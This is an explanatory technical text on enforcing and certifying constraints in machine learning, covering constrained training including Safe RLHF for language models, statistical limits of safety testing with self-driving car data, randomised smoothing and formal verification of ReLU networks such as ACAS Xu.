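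The parameter $\delta$ bounds the chance that a run returns an unfair model, not the chance that a returned model is unfair. Suppose 1,000 developers each run the algorithm with $\delta = 0.05$ on a problem where every candidate is unfair. Up to about 50 candidates will pass by luck, and the other developers will get no solution. The guarantee holds, because at most about 5% of runs returned an unfair model, even though every returned model is unfair. A developer should therefore be more cautious about a pass that comes after many runs with no solution.

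### Models that cannot break the rule

A developer can build some constraints into a model's structure, so that no setting of the parameters breaks them. For example, to ensure that predicted risk never rises with income, the developer can feed the network the negative of income, require every weight between that input and the output to be zero or positive, and use only units whose output never falls as their input grows. Raising income can then only lower the predicted risk or leave it unchanged. The restriction on the weights makes the model less flexible, because it also rules out many networks that satisfy the constraint.

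The rule that diabetes risk cannot fall over a longer period is even easier to build in. Instead of predicting each period separately, the network can output the chance $h_j$ of developing diabetes in year $j$ for someone who has not yet done so. The risk over $k$ years is then

$$1 - (1-h_1)(1-h_2)\cdots(1-h_k)$$

Each further year multiplies the product by a number no greater than 1, so the risk never falls.

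A projection layer replaces a forbidden output with the nearest permitted one. Suppose a network scores a traffic light 0.8 for red and 0.7 for green, and the layer requires the two scores to add up to at most 1. The nearest permitted scores are 0.55 and 0.45. With a threshold of 0.5, the network now reports only red. Giunchiglia (2026), in *Can Requirements Make Machine Learning Safer?*, argues for compiling logical requirements into networks in this general way, both for systems that generate data and for those that make predictions. A projection layer guarantees a consistent output but not a correct one, since the light may be green. A layer that processes one output at a time also cannot enforce a constraint that compares two applicants.

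Each of these designs suits a particular type of rule. *SaDe*, by Goyal, Dumancic and Blockeel, is a more general method that gives the constraint to a solver, a program that reasons about formulas. If $f(x) = ax + b$ must be positive for every $x$ from 0 to 1, a solver can replace this infinite set of conditions with two conditions on the parameters, $b > 0$ and $a + b > 0$. At each training step, SaDe computes a direction that would reduce the loss. The solver then searches a small region in that direction for parameters that satisfy the constraint for all inputs and fit as many of a few training examples as possible.

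Goyal and colleagues tested SaDe on linear models, including one that predicts five types of household expense. One constraint required the expenses to total less than the household's income. Of the 1,000 records, 862 broke a constraint. When the researchers trained a model with a penalty instead, they could construct a nearby input that made the model break a constraint for 77% of the training records. The model trained with SaDe had no such inputs. SaDe's accuracy did not differ significantly from the penalty method's on any of three tasks, but training took roughly 2, 6 and 30 times as long.

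*DeepSaDe* (2023) extends the method to small neural networks by using the solver only for the last layer and ordinary training for the other layers. The networks satisfied the constraints completely on five tasks. The table gives the results for two of them.

| | DeepSaDe | Comparison network |
|---|---|---|
| Household expenses: predictions that obey the constraints | 100% | 93.5% |
| Household expenses: mean squared error | 38.4 | 30.5 |
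| Household expenses: training time | 28 hours | 4 minutes |
| Four handwritten digits: predictions that obey the constraint | 100% | 88% |
| Four handwritten digits: all four read correctly | 6.6% | 23.9% |

In the first task, the comparison network was trained with a penalty, but 97% of the records still had counterexamples near them. In the second, the digits had to add up to more than 10, and the comparison network was trained without any constraint. A network that reads all four digits correctly 6.6% of the time is of little use, even if it reliably obeys the rule. DeepSaDe also needs constraints written in terms of the inputs and outputs, so it cannot enforce a rule about pedestrians in a camera image. Other researchers train the network so that it is easier to prove afterwards that it satisfies the constraint.

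### Constraints on language models

Chatbot developers face a similar choice between penalties and limits. They often train a model to maximise a single score that mixes helpfulness with harmlessness. In 2023, Dai and colleagues at Peking University separated the two in a method called Safe RLHF. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the training on annotators' preferences described earlier.) Annotators judged helpfulness and harmlessness separately, and the researchers fitted a reward model to the helpfulness judgements and a cost model to the harmlessness judgements. They then fine-tuned a language model to maximise the average reward while keeping the average cost below a limit, adjusting the multiplier on the cost during training.

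After three rounds of this training, the share of harmful answers from the 7-billion-parameter model Alpaca fell from 53% to about 2.5% on the researchers' test prompts. When they used fixed penalty weights instead, the model tended to be either less helpful or more harmful.

A limit on the average cost still allows individual harmful answers. If 99 answers have a cost of −1 and one has a cost of 50, the average is −0.49, which satisfies a limit of zero. In 2024, Peng and colleagues proposed rectified policy optimization, which penalises violations on each prompt separately, so a very safe answer to one prompt cannot make up for a harmful answer to another.

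In 2025, Botong Zhang and colleagues, including Ribeiro, noted that the alternating updates often fail to converge on language models. Their method optimises the language model for each value of the multiplier before changing the multiplier. They proved that the result is close to the best constrained model, apart from an error due to the limited range of functions the model can represent. The same year, Chittepu and colleagues, including Thomas, turned Safe RLHF into a Seldonian algorithm, which fine-tunes a model under a deliberately strict cost limit and returns it only if it passes a safety test. They tested the algorithm on three models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, far smaller than leading commercial systems.

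The safety test makes the evidence considerably stronger, but it bounds the score from the cost model, which is a neural network fitted to annotators' judgements. If the cost model fails to detect some type of harm, a language model that causes such harm can pass the test at any confidence level.

### When optimisation fails

The alternating method can fail even when a suitable model exists. For example, a lender might have three models to choose from and want the approval rates of two groups to differ by at most 5 percentage points.

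| Model | Error rate | Approval gap |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 10 points |
| B | 14% | 5 points |
| C | 16% | 0 points |

Model B is the most accurate model that meets the limit, but training does not select it for any multiplier. With multiplier $\lambda$, models A, B and C score $10 + 10\lambda$, $14 + 5\lambda$ and $16$, and training selects the model with the lowest score. B scores lower than A only if $\lambda$ is above 0.8, and lower than C only if $\lambda$ is below 0.4. The method therefore alternates between A, which breaks the limit, and C, which is less accurate than necessary.

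Choosing between A and C by coin toss would meet the limit on average, with an error rate of 13%. Some algorithms return such random mixtures, but applicants may reasonably object to a coin toss deciding their loans. A flexible enough network could avoid the coin toss by acting like A on some inputs and like C on others, which is why the theorems require varied networks.

With real networks, the developer cannot tell in advance whether this problem will arise. Chamon and colleagues prove that their algorithm estimates the best achievable loss, but they state that the final network need not satisfy the constraints, even approximately. Their guarantee on the constraints covers only a random choice among the networks from all the rounds.

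Rahimi, Pougkakiotis and Kalogerias (2026), in *Constrained Learning with Universally Learnable Concept Classes*, narrow this theoretical gap. They define a quantity that measures how far the trained model can violate its constraints even with unlimited data, and show that it is zero in well-behaved problems. Their result concerns kernel methods, an older family of models, and assumes that the trained models behave regularly as the data grow. They also prove that for such flexible models, no single number of examples is enough for every possible source of data. For neural networks, a developer still has to check the finished model.

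### Averages and changing populations

A model that satisfies its constraint may still treat some people badly. Suppose a lender requires its model to refuse no more than 5% of good applicants. The model refuses 2% of good applicants in cities and 14% in the countryside. If 80% of good applicants live in cities, the overall rate is 4.4%, so the model satisfies the constraint. The lender could add a separate limit for rural applicants, but only if it has thought of that group and has enough rural records to enforce the limit.

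If the lender then expands and the rural share doubles to 40%, the overall rate rises to 6.8%. The model now breaks the constraint, although the model itself has not changed. Multipliers and held-out tests cannot prevent this, because both depend on data from the old population. The same applies to the Brazilian grade predictions if later students differ from the 43,303 in the data.

Constraints that hold by construction, like proofs, are less vulnerable to such changes. However, SaDe's guarantee holds only within the range of inputs given to the solver, which by default runs from the smallest to the largest value in the training data. The guarantee would then not cover an applicant who earns more than anyone in that data.

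## How much can testing certify?

After training, the developer still needs evidence about the finished model. Testing on randomly drawn cases can provide this evidence for almost any system, but ruling out rarer failures requires more cases.

### Counting clean trials

Suppose a system fails on a share $p$ of the cases it meets, and a tester draws $n$ cases independently. The chance of seeing no failure is $(1-p)^n$. A tester who wants 95% confidence rules out every value of $p$ that would make a clean run less than 5% likely. With $\delta = 0.05$, the largest value that remains is

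$$p_U = 1 - \delta^{1/n} \approx \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

To show with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 1%, a tester needs $n$ trials without a failure, where $0.99^n \le 0.05$. The smallest such $n$ is 299. Raising the confidence to 99% takes only 459 trials, but showing that the rate is below a tenth of that limit multiplies the number of trials by about ten. Aviation engineers often aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Showing this by testing alone would take about 3 billion hours without such a failure, or 342,000 years for a single copy of the system.

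Few long tests are completely clean. Clopper and Pearson published the standard method for tests with failures in 1934. If the tester sees $k$ failures, the upper limit $p_U$ is the rate at which $k$ or fewer failures would have had probability $\delta$:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}\,p_U^{\,i}\,(1-p_U)^{n-i}=\delta$$

With $k=0$ this reduces to the earlier formula. A matching equation gives a lower limit, and a tester who wants both limits divides $\delta$ between them. The table shows how many trials it takes to put the upper limit below 1% at 95% confidence.

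| Failures seen | Trials needed | Observed failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 0% |
| 1 | 473 | 0.21% |
| 2 | 628 | 0.32% |
| 3 | 773 | 0.39% |

The lower limit on the failure rate can show that a system is bad. In *Lumos*, Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen-VL, a model that answers questions about images, on driving scenes. They found that it gives incorrect and unsafe answers at least 90% of the time for right turns in the rain. A small test can reveal a failure this common, but ruling out a rare failure requires a very large one.

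### Miles without a death

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applies the zero-failure formula to self-driving cars. In the United States in 2013, crashes killed 1.09 people for every 100 million miles driven. If each mile is a trial, a fleet must drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

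Measuring the death rate takes many more miles than bounding it. The relative error in a count of $x$ events is roughly $1.96/\sqrt{x}$ at 95% confidence, so an estimate accurate to within 20% needs about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. Injuries are more common, so bounding their rate takes fewer miles. At the reported human rate of 77 per 100 million miles, about 4 million miles without an injury would be enough. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not show that cars were safe enough, in terms of deaths and injuries, before they went on sale.

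### What driverless fleets have shown

Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. It reports 95% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. That is about 3 crashes, compared with the 58 expected of human drivers. The upper end of the 95% interval for a count of 3 is 8.8, which would still be 85% fewer crashes if the human figure is treated as exact.

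An independent study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), supports the direction of this result. It covered about 50 million driverless Waymo miles up to the end of 2024. Companies had to report minor scrapes that human drivers would ignore, so the researchers read each report and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. By this standard, Waymo's crash rate was 68% below the human rate. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) puts the reduction in injury crashes at 81%, close to Waymo's own 82% for its longer record. The IIHS study still relied on Waymo's mileage figures, and the results varied by city, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

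Waymo's comparison with human drivers leaves out some harm. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes a Waymo that took a wrong route in October 2025 and stopped in a lane of a San Francisco freeway. A car swerving around it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Nothing touched the Waymo. The comparison excludes freeways, and it also excludes crashes without contact because police data on human drivers leave them out too.

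The evidence on deaths is much weaker. In *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, Zipper (2026) counted two fatal crashes in about 127 million miles, and Waymo was not directly responsible for either. He quotes a researcher who notes that this rate is higher than the American average of one death per 80 million miles, or 1.25 per 100 million. But with only two crashes, the 95% interval for the rate runs from 0.2 to 5.7 per 100 million miles, so the record was compatible with a fleet several times safer than human drivers or several times more dangerous.

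That comparison also mixes units. Waymo gives the example of two cars that each drive 100 miles and then collide. Together they have one crash in 200 miles, but each car has crashed once in 100 miles. Dividing national deaths by the miles of all vehicles therefore gives a lower rate than dividing every fatal crash that involves a particular fleet by that fleet's miles.

Waymo says it still has too few miles to draw a conclusion about deaths. With two deaths in the record, Kalra and Paddock's method would require about 578 million miles, and the engineer Philip Koopman estimates that a clear comparison needs about 2 billion. The record supports the narrower claim that Waymo's cars have had far fewer injury crashes than average human drivers on ordinary streets in five urban areas. It provides little evidence about other fleets. Waymo's American competitors do not publish the mileage needed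 to calculate a crash rate. China's Apollo Go has announced more than 118 million driverless miles, but the Chinese government does not release crash data.

### Ultra-reliable software

At 25 miles per hour, human driving causes about one death per 3.7 million hours. The aviation target is about 270 times stricter. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that no statistical method could establish such a low rate. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight would run for an average of 10 billion hours before failing. Even 10,000 copies running at once would take 114 years, on average, to produce one failure.

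They then examined three possible shortcuts. The first is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 98% to 0.08% as its developers removed six bugs. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 bugs were removed, but finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

Running tests faster than real time helps only when the system receives inputs slowly. If each test takes a tenth of a second, testing a system that receives one input a day would take 1.3 years. A flight controller handles ten inputs a second, so testing it would still take over a million years.

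The remaining shortcut is redundancy. If two separately written programs each fail once in 100,000 hours, and their failures are independent, they will fail together about once in 10 billion hours. But the failures may not be independent, because different programmers may make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. Confirming by observation that joint failures are this rare takes as long as testing an ultra-reliable system directly.

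Later researchers have mostly accepted the arithmetic. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, agrees that only relatively modest levels of reliability can be justified scientifically. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, shows that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, quotes the software reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini, who points out that the driving calculation assumes accident-free driving is the only evidence.

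### Adding other evidence

An assessor who has other evidence can combine it with test results by Bayes' rule. Suppose that, from the design and earlier checks, an assessor is 90% sure that a fleet's death rate is practically zero, and gives the other 10% to a rate equal to the human one, $p$. After $n$ miles without a death, the probability of the bad case is

$$\frac{0.1\,e^{-np}}{0.9 + 0.1\,e^{-np}}$$

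This falls below 5% after about 69 million miles, a quarter of the original requirement. The same prior belief would cut aviation's 3 billion hours to about 750 million, which is still impossible to test. Most of the final confidence comes from the initial 90%, so the assessor has to justify that number with evidence other than driving.

In 2012, Littlewood and Rushby proposed a more careful use of redundancy, which pairs a complex program with one so simple that it may contain no faults. If the complex program fails once in 10,000 uses, and there is a 1% chance that the simple one contains any fault, both fail together at most about once in a million uses. The assessor does not have to assume that two faulty programs fail independently. However, the 1% is a judgement about the quality of a design or proof, and a mistake in the requirements could affect both programs.

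Simulation saves time by concentrating on dangerous situations. Suppose one kind of near-collision occurs once in a million miles. If a car handles 3,000 random simulated examples without failing, its failure rate in that situation is below 0.1% at 95% confidence. Multiplying the two rates gives less than one failure of this kind in a billion miles, which no fleet could establish by driving. Waymo used a similar idea when it reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and put its software in the place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

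These results depend on how realistic the simulator is and how complete the list of dangers is. Reconstructed human crashes test whether the software avoids human mistakes, but not whether it makes new ones, such as stopping in a freeway lane because the car is not qualified to continue.

### Setting a threshold with a guarantee

Test data can also help a developer adjust a system. A pedestrian detector gives each object a score and reports those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold misses fewer pedestrians but causes more false alarms. Conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in 2022, sets the threshold so that the expected loss stays below a limit $\alpha$.

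The loss here is the share of pedestrians missed in a scene, which lies between 0 and 1 and never rises as the threshold falls. The developer collects $n$ labelled scenes that played no part in training, calculates the average loss $\hat{R}(\lambda)$ at each threshold $\lambda$, and picks the highest threshold at which

$$\frac{n\,\hat{R}(\lambda) + 1}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

and at which every lower threshold also passes. For a limit of 5% and 999 scenes, the losses may add up to at most 49, an average of 4.9%. The extra 1 in the formula allows for the next scene, which at worst has a loss of 1. If the new scene comes from the same source as the others, any of the 1,000 scenes was equally likely to come last, so its expected loss is at most 5%.

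This guarantee is weaker than a Clopper-Pearson limit. It averages over all the sets of scenes the developer might have collected, so an unlucky set can produce a threshold that misses more than 5% of pedestrians. It also averages over pedestrians, so a detector that meets the limit could still miss most children in fog. A developer who needs a certificate for one threshold can test that threshold on fresh scenes.

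### What the calculations assume

All these calculations treat the trials as independent. Suppose a tester uses 3,000 video frames from 30 recordings, and the detector either succeeds on every frame of a recording or fails on every frame. The tester then has only 30 independent observations, and a clean result shows that the failure rate is below 9.5%, not below 0.1%. Cars that run the same software can also fail together. Many Waymos froze during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, and Apollo Go cars stopped across Wuhan in April 2026, apparently causing several crashes.

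The trials must also resemble the conditions of use. If no situation is more than $k$ times as common in use as it was in testing, the failure rate in use is at most $k$ times the tested limit. A bound of 0.1% becomes 0.5% when $k$ is 5. No $k$ is large enough for a situation that occurs in use but never occurred in testing. Waymo's cities have little snow, so its record gives no bound for snowy roads. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) points out that a fair comparison with human drivers likewise depends on geography and operating conditions as well as miles. Waymo adjusts the human figures for the parts of each city where it drives, but lacks the data to adjust for the time of day.

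Repeated testing also weakens the guarantee. Suppose a developer tests 20 versions of a system, each of which fails 1% of the time, on 299 fresh cases each. Each version has a 5% chance of showing no failures, so the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Dividing the permitted 5% error by 20 corrects for this and raises the requirement to 597 cases per version. The Seldonian safety test needs a similar correction when a developer runs it repeatedly. Extending a test after a failure also weakens the guarantee. A tester who plans 299 trials, sees one failure and continues to 473 will pass a system with a 1% failure rate about 7.6% of the time, although either test alone would pass it about 5% of the time.

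The system must also stay the same. Waymo combines miles from all its software releases because splitting them would leave too few for each. Koopman argues that companies should "reset the odometer" after major updates. Waymo drove about 17 million miles a month in the first half of 2026, so a single release would have to run for about 16 months without a death to reach 275 million miles.

An update meant to improve safety may also fail. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because cars had driven past stopped school buses. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that American regulators began examining the fix in November 2026, after finding that most of the reported incidents had happened since Waymo deployed it. Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions, so a crash rate would not have revealed the problem.

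### When someone chooses the inputs

Random testing does not protect against an adversary, who can look for the rare inputs on which a system fails. Chamon and colleagues did this when they attacked their clothing classifier. Randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter made practical in 2019, uses sampling to guarantee that no small change to a given image will alter the answer.

The method adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy, and returns the most common answer. The noise has a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every colour value. Suppose the network returns "stop sign" for a share $p_A$ of all possible noisy copies, with $p_A$ above one half. An attacker who changes the image by a distance $r$ shifts the whole cloud of copies by that distance. Cohen and colleagues proved that, however the network behaves, the share of "stop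 sign" answers cannot fall below

$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - r/\sigma\big)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. This stays above one half, so the answer cannot change, as long as $r$ is smaller than

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$$

With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p_A = 0.99$, the radius is $0.5 \times 2.33 = 1.16$. This distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in the colour values, each on a scale from 0 to 1.

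Nobody can calculate $p_A$ exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues classified 100,000 noisy copies of each image and used the Clopper-Pearson lower limit on $p_A$ at 99.9% confidence. The copies are independent because the tester generates the noise. But the number of copies limits the radius that can be certified. Even if all 100,000 receive the same answer, the lower limit is 99.993%, which gives a radius of 1.9 when $\sigma$ is 0.5.

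Researchers compare such methods by certified accuracy, the share of test images that the system is guaranteed to classify correctly under every change up to a given size, called the radius. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, Cohen and colleagues reached 49% at a radius of 0.5. In 2022 Carlini and colleagues reached 71% by using an image-generating model to remove the noise before passing the picture to an ordinary classifier. Many later methods keep this design, which takes a lot of computation for each decision because the system has to process many noisy copies of every image.

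A radius of 0.5 is small. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, it allows an attacker to change every colour value by about a third of one brightness level out of 256, or a single value by half its range. A sticker that shifts every colour value in a 20 by 20 pixel area by half its range moves the image a distance of about 17. Several groups proved in 2020 that when the limit applies to each pixel separately, the largest change that smoothing can certify shrinks as images get larger.

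## Can a neural network be proved to satisfy a constraint?

Randomised smoothing treats the network as a black box, so it can certify only one image at a time, at a confidence level. A verifier that reads the weights can prove that no input in a stated range breaks the specification. Most of these proofs concern networks built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero:

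$$\text{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$$

The unit is active when its input is positive and inactive when its input is negative. In either state, its output is a linear function of its input. If the state of every unit were known, the whole network would reduce to a linear formula, and its largest value over a range would be easy to find. Verification is difficult because the states change from one input to the next.

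### A proof by hand

Consider a network with one input $x$ between −1 and 1, two ReLUs and the output

$$y = \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$$

The claim to prove is that $y \le 1$. It is true because $y$ is the absolute value of $x$, but a verifier has to establish this from the weights.

The method that needs the least computation is bound propagation, which computes, layer by layer, bounds on the network's values that hold for every input in the range. Its simplest form uses intervals. Each unit receives a number between −1 and 1, so it outputs a number between 0 and 1, and the sum lies between 0 and 2. This proves that $y \le 2$, which is correct but too weak. The calculation adds the two units' maximum outputs, but they can't occur together, because the first unit outputs 1 only when $x = 1$ and the second only when $x = -1$.

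Splitting the range at $x = 0$ solves the problem. When $x$ is zero or more, the second unit outputs zero and $y = x$, which is at most 1. When $x$ is zero or less, the first unit outputs zero and $y = -x$, which is also at most 1. The two cases cover every input, so the claim holds.

A verifier can also prove the claim without splitting by using better limits. If a unit's input $z$ lies between a negative number $l$ and a positive number $u$, the graph of the ReLU never rises above the straight line that joins its two ends:

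$$\text{ReLU}(z) \le \frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l}$$

With $l = -1$ and $u = 1$, this gives $\text{ReLU}(x) \le (x+1)/2$ and $\text{ReLU}(-x) \le (-x+1)/2$. Adding the two inequalities cancels $x$ and gives $y \le 1$. Intervals could not prove this bound because they discard the fact that both units depend on the same $x$, which the linear bounds preserve.

Straight lines are not always enough. Suppose the network is instead

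$$y = \text{ReLU}(x) - 2\,\text{ReLU}(x - 0.5)$$

on the same range, and the claim is that $y \le 0.6$. The output climbs from 0 at $x = 0$ to a peak of 0.5 at $x = 0.5$, then falls back to 0 at $x = 1$, so this claim is also true. The second unit has a minus sign, so an upper limit on $y$ requires a lower limit on that unit. Any line $\text{ReLU}(z) \ge \alpha z$ with a slope $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 will do. Together with the earlier upper line for the first unit, it gives

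$$y \le \frac{x+1}{2} - 2\alpha(x - 0.5) = 0.5 + \alpha + (0.5 - 2\alpha)\,x$$

A slope of 0 proves only that $y \le 1$. The best slope, 1/4, proves that $y \le 0.75$, which is still weaker than the claim. Splitting the input range at $x = 0$ completes the proof. Below zero, both units are inactive and $y = 0$. Above zero, the first unit outputs exactly $x$, and a slope of 1/2 for the second gives $y \le x - (x - 0.5) = 0.5$.

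### Branch and bound

Modern verifiers automate these steps. In a network with many layers, the verifier writes limits for the last layer in terms of the layer before it, substitutes that layer's own limits, and continues back to the input, whose range it knows. It then combines these limits with splitting in a procedure called branch and bound:

1. It searches for a counterexample, often with an attack such as projected gradient descent, and stops if it finds one.
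2. It computes straight-line limits on the output, adjusting the slopes to make them as tight as possible, and stops if they prove the claim.
3. Otherwise it splits the problem in two, either by dividing the input range or by treating one undecided unit first as active and then as inactive. It repeats the procedure on each part.

The claim is proved when every part is proved. A single counterexample in any part refutes it.

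The University of Pennsylvania's *Lecture 8* (2024) distinguishes soundness, which rules out false proofs, from completeness, the ability to prove every specification that holds. Bound propagation alone is sound but incomplete, because its limits can be too loose to prove a true claim, like the 0.75 above. Splitting makes the method complete for ReLU networks, given enough time. Once the verifier has fixed the state of every unit, the remaining problem is linear, and a standard algorithm can solve it exactly.

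### Why the problem is hard but decidable

"Enough time" can be very long. A network with $n$ units has up to $2^n$ combinations of states, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$ for 300 units. A cleverer method might avoid checking most of them, but Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that the problem is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it, but finding one is as hard as the hardest problems whose solutions are easy to check.

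Their proof turns logic puzzles into networks. In a puzzle called 3-SAT, each clause is a condition such as "$a$ or $b$ or not $c$", and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies every clause. Writing true as 1 and false as 0, one ReLU can represent this clause:

$$y_1 = 1 - \text{ReLU}\big(1 - a - b - (1-c)\big)$$

If at least one part of the clause is true, the number inside the ReLU is zero or negative, so $y_1 = 1$. If all three parts are false, that number is 1 and $y_1 = 0$. The network adds up the results for all $m$ clauses, and the total can reach $m$ only if the puzzle has a solution. Extra units can rule out inputs between 0 and 1. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore solve every such puzzle quickly, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

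Rice's theorem (1953) concerns properties of what a program computes, as opposed to how its code is written. It states that no procedure can decide for every program whether it has a given property of this kind, unless all programs have the property or none do. The proof relies on programs that may run forever, since no procedure can determine for every program whether it will stop.

A feed-forward network always stops because it has no loops and performs the same fixed series of steps on every input. The University of Pennsylvania slides call this a straight-line program. For a ReLU network and a linear specification, a verifier can check the $2^n$ combinations of ReLU states one at a time and is certain to finish with the right answer. Whether the network meets the specification is therefore decidable. This is compatible with Rice's theorem, which concerns programs in general and not this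 restricted class. The same reasoning does not extend to a controller that may act on its surroundings for an unlimited time, or to a language model that may write text of unlimited length.

NP-completeness describes the worst case, and many practical problems are much easier. Katz and colleagues based their verifier, Reluplex, on the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear problems. Reluplex lets a unit's input and output be temporarily inconsistent, then corrects them. Katz and colleagues illustrate it with the equations of the two-unit network above, asking whether an input between 0 and 1 can produce an output between 0.5 and 1.

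Every value starts at zero, so the output is too small. Reluplex raises it to 0.5 and sets the first unit's output to 0.5 to match. That unit's input is still 0, so Reluplex raises it to 0.5 too, which requires $x = 0.5$. The second unit then receives −0.5 and correctly outputs 0, so Reluplex has found an answer without splitting any unit into cases.

In larger networks, Reluplex splits a unit only after repairing it five times. Katz and colleagues found that after splitting about 10% of the units, the limits on the rest often determined their states.

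### Collision avoidance for drones

Reluplex was tested on an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. The system gives one of five outputs: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Its developers had stored the advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, a size that raised concerns about using it on certified aircraft hardware. They replaced the table with 45 neural networks that take up less than 3 megabytes in total.

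Each network covers one combination of the previous advice and the time until the two aircraft lose their vertical separation. Its five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), two angles and two speeds. It has 300 ReLUs in six layers and scores each piece of advice, with the lowest score being best. Earlier certification work on such systems used 1.5 million simulated encounters, which cannot rule out a fault between the tested points.

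Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, some on many networks and others on only one.

| Property | Result |
|---|---|
| 1. If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit | Proved for 41 networks, undecided for 4 |
| 2. In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst choice | Proved for 1 network, refuted for 35 |
| 3 and 4. If the intruder is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two sets of conditions) | Each proved for 42 networks |
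| 5, 6, 9 and 10. The advice is consistent within a particular region, such as "strong right" when the intruder is near and approaching from the left | Each proved for 1 network |
| 7. If the vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | Undecided for 1 network |
| 8. If the vertical separation is large and the previous advice was "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | Refuted for 1 network |

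They proved 130 cases, refuted 36 and left 5 undecided. Checking Property 1 took about 110 hours and 1.5 million splits, a tiny fraction of the possible combinations. Their program used rounded arithmetic, so these proofs were not strictly sound.

A counterexample shows that the network does not meet the specification, but not which of the two is wrong. The counterexamples to property 2 were acceptable, because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, even when the intruder is far away. The counterexample to property 8 exposed a real fault, in which the network differed from the original table. Simulations had also revealed this fault, and the researchers planned to correct it by retraining the network.

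The same networks are now a standard test for verifiers. In a 2026 competition, three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu queries, proving 139 and refuting 47, with a time limit of about two minutes per query. In 2017, proofs of property 1 took nearly three hours on average. The competition also included 50 new queries about whether ACAS Xu networks are monotonic, and the tools found a counterexample in every case.

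These proofs cover only the network, not the aircraft's motion, so they don't show that an aircraft following the network's advice will avoid a collision. Sasaki et al. describe a companion competition for verifying a network together with the system it controls.

### What verifiers could prove in 2026

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has compared tools every year since 2020. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) ranked seven tools, and the 2026 edition ranked thirteen. Ladner and colleagues report that the 2026 main track had 24 sets of problems, with 467 networks and 3,373 queries, each consisting of a network, a specification and a time limit. The organisers ran every tool on rented computers of equal cost.

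A tool earned 10 points for each correct proof or counterexample and lost 150 for a wrong answer, so guessing would lower its score on average. The table shows the four leading tools and a deliberately simple one called SuperSimple. Faulty answers include cases where a tool reported a counterexample but did not supply it.

| Tool | Queries solved | Proved | Refuted | Faulty answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
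| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| vibecheck | 3,108 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 2,679 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| SuperSimple | 1,551 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |

The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 94% of the queries and had also won in 2025. It uses the branch-and-bound procedure described above. The α refers to the adjustable slopes, and the β to a method for including the splits in the limits. SuperSimple searches for a counterexample and then computes straight-line limits once, without splitting. It found most of the counterexamples but only about a quarter as many proofs as the winner. The lack of splitting probably explains much of this gap, although SuperSimple also ran without a graphics processor.

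The networks ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million, but size did not reliably predict difficulty. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 queries about the largest network, an image classifier called VGG16. Some of these queries allowed changes to only a few pixels, which leaves most units in a fixed state. The same tool proved only 123 of 200 queries about two vision transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters each. Transformers, the type of network behind chatbots, contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLUs. The designers of the transformer problem set had also removed the queries that simple methods could settle.

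Another set, ReluSplitter, shows that the difficulty of a proof depends on how a network represents its function. Its designers rewrote networks to compute the same outputs with more units whose state was undecided, which makes proofs harder.

### Checking the verifiers

For most queries, nobody knows the right answer in advance. When tools disagree, the organisers run the network on the reported counterexample, and if the output violates the specification, the tools that claimed a proof lose points. A false proof earns full marks if no tool finds a counterexample.

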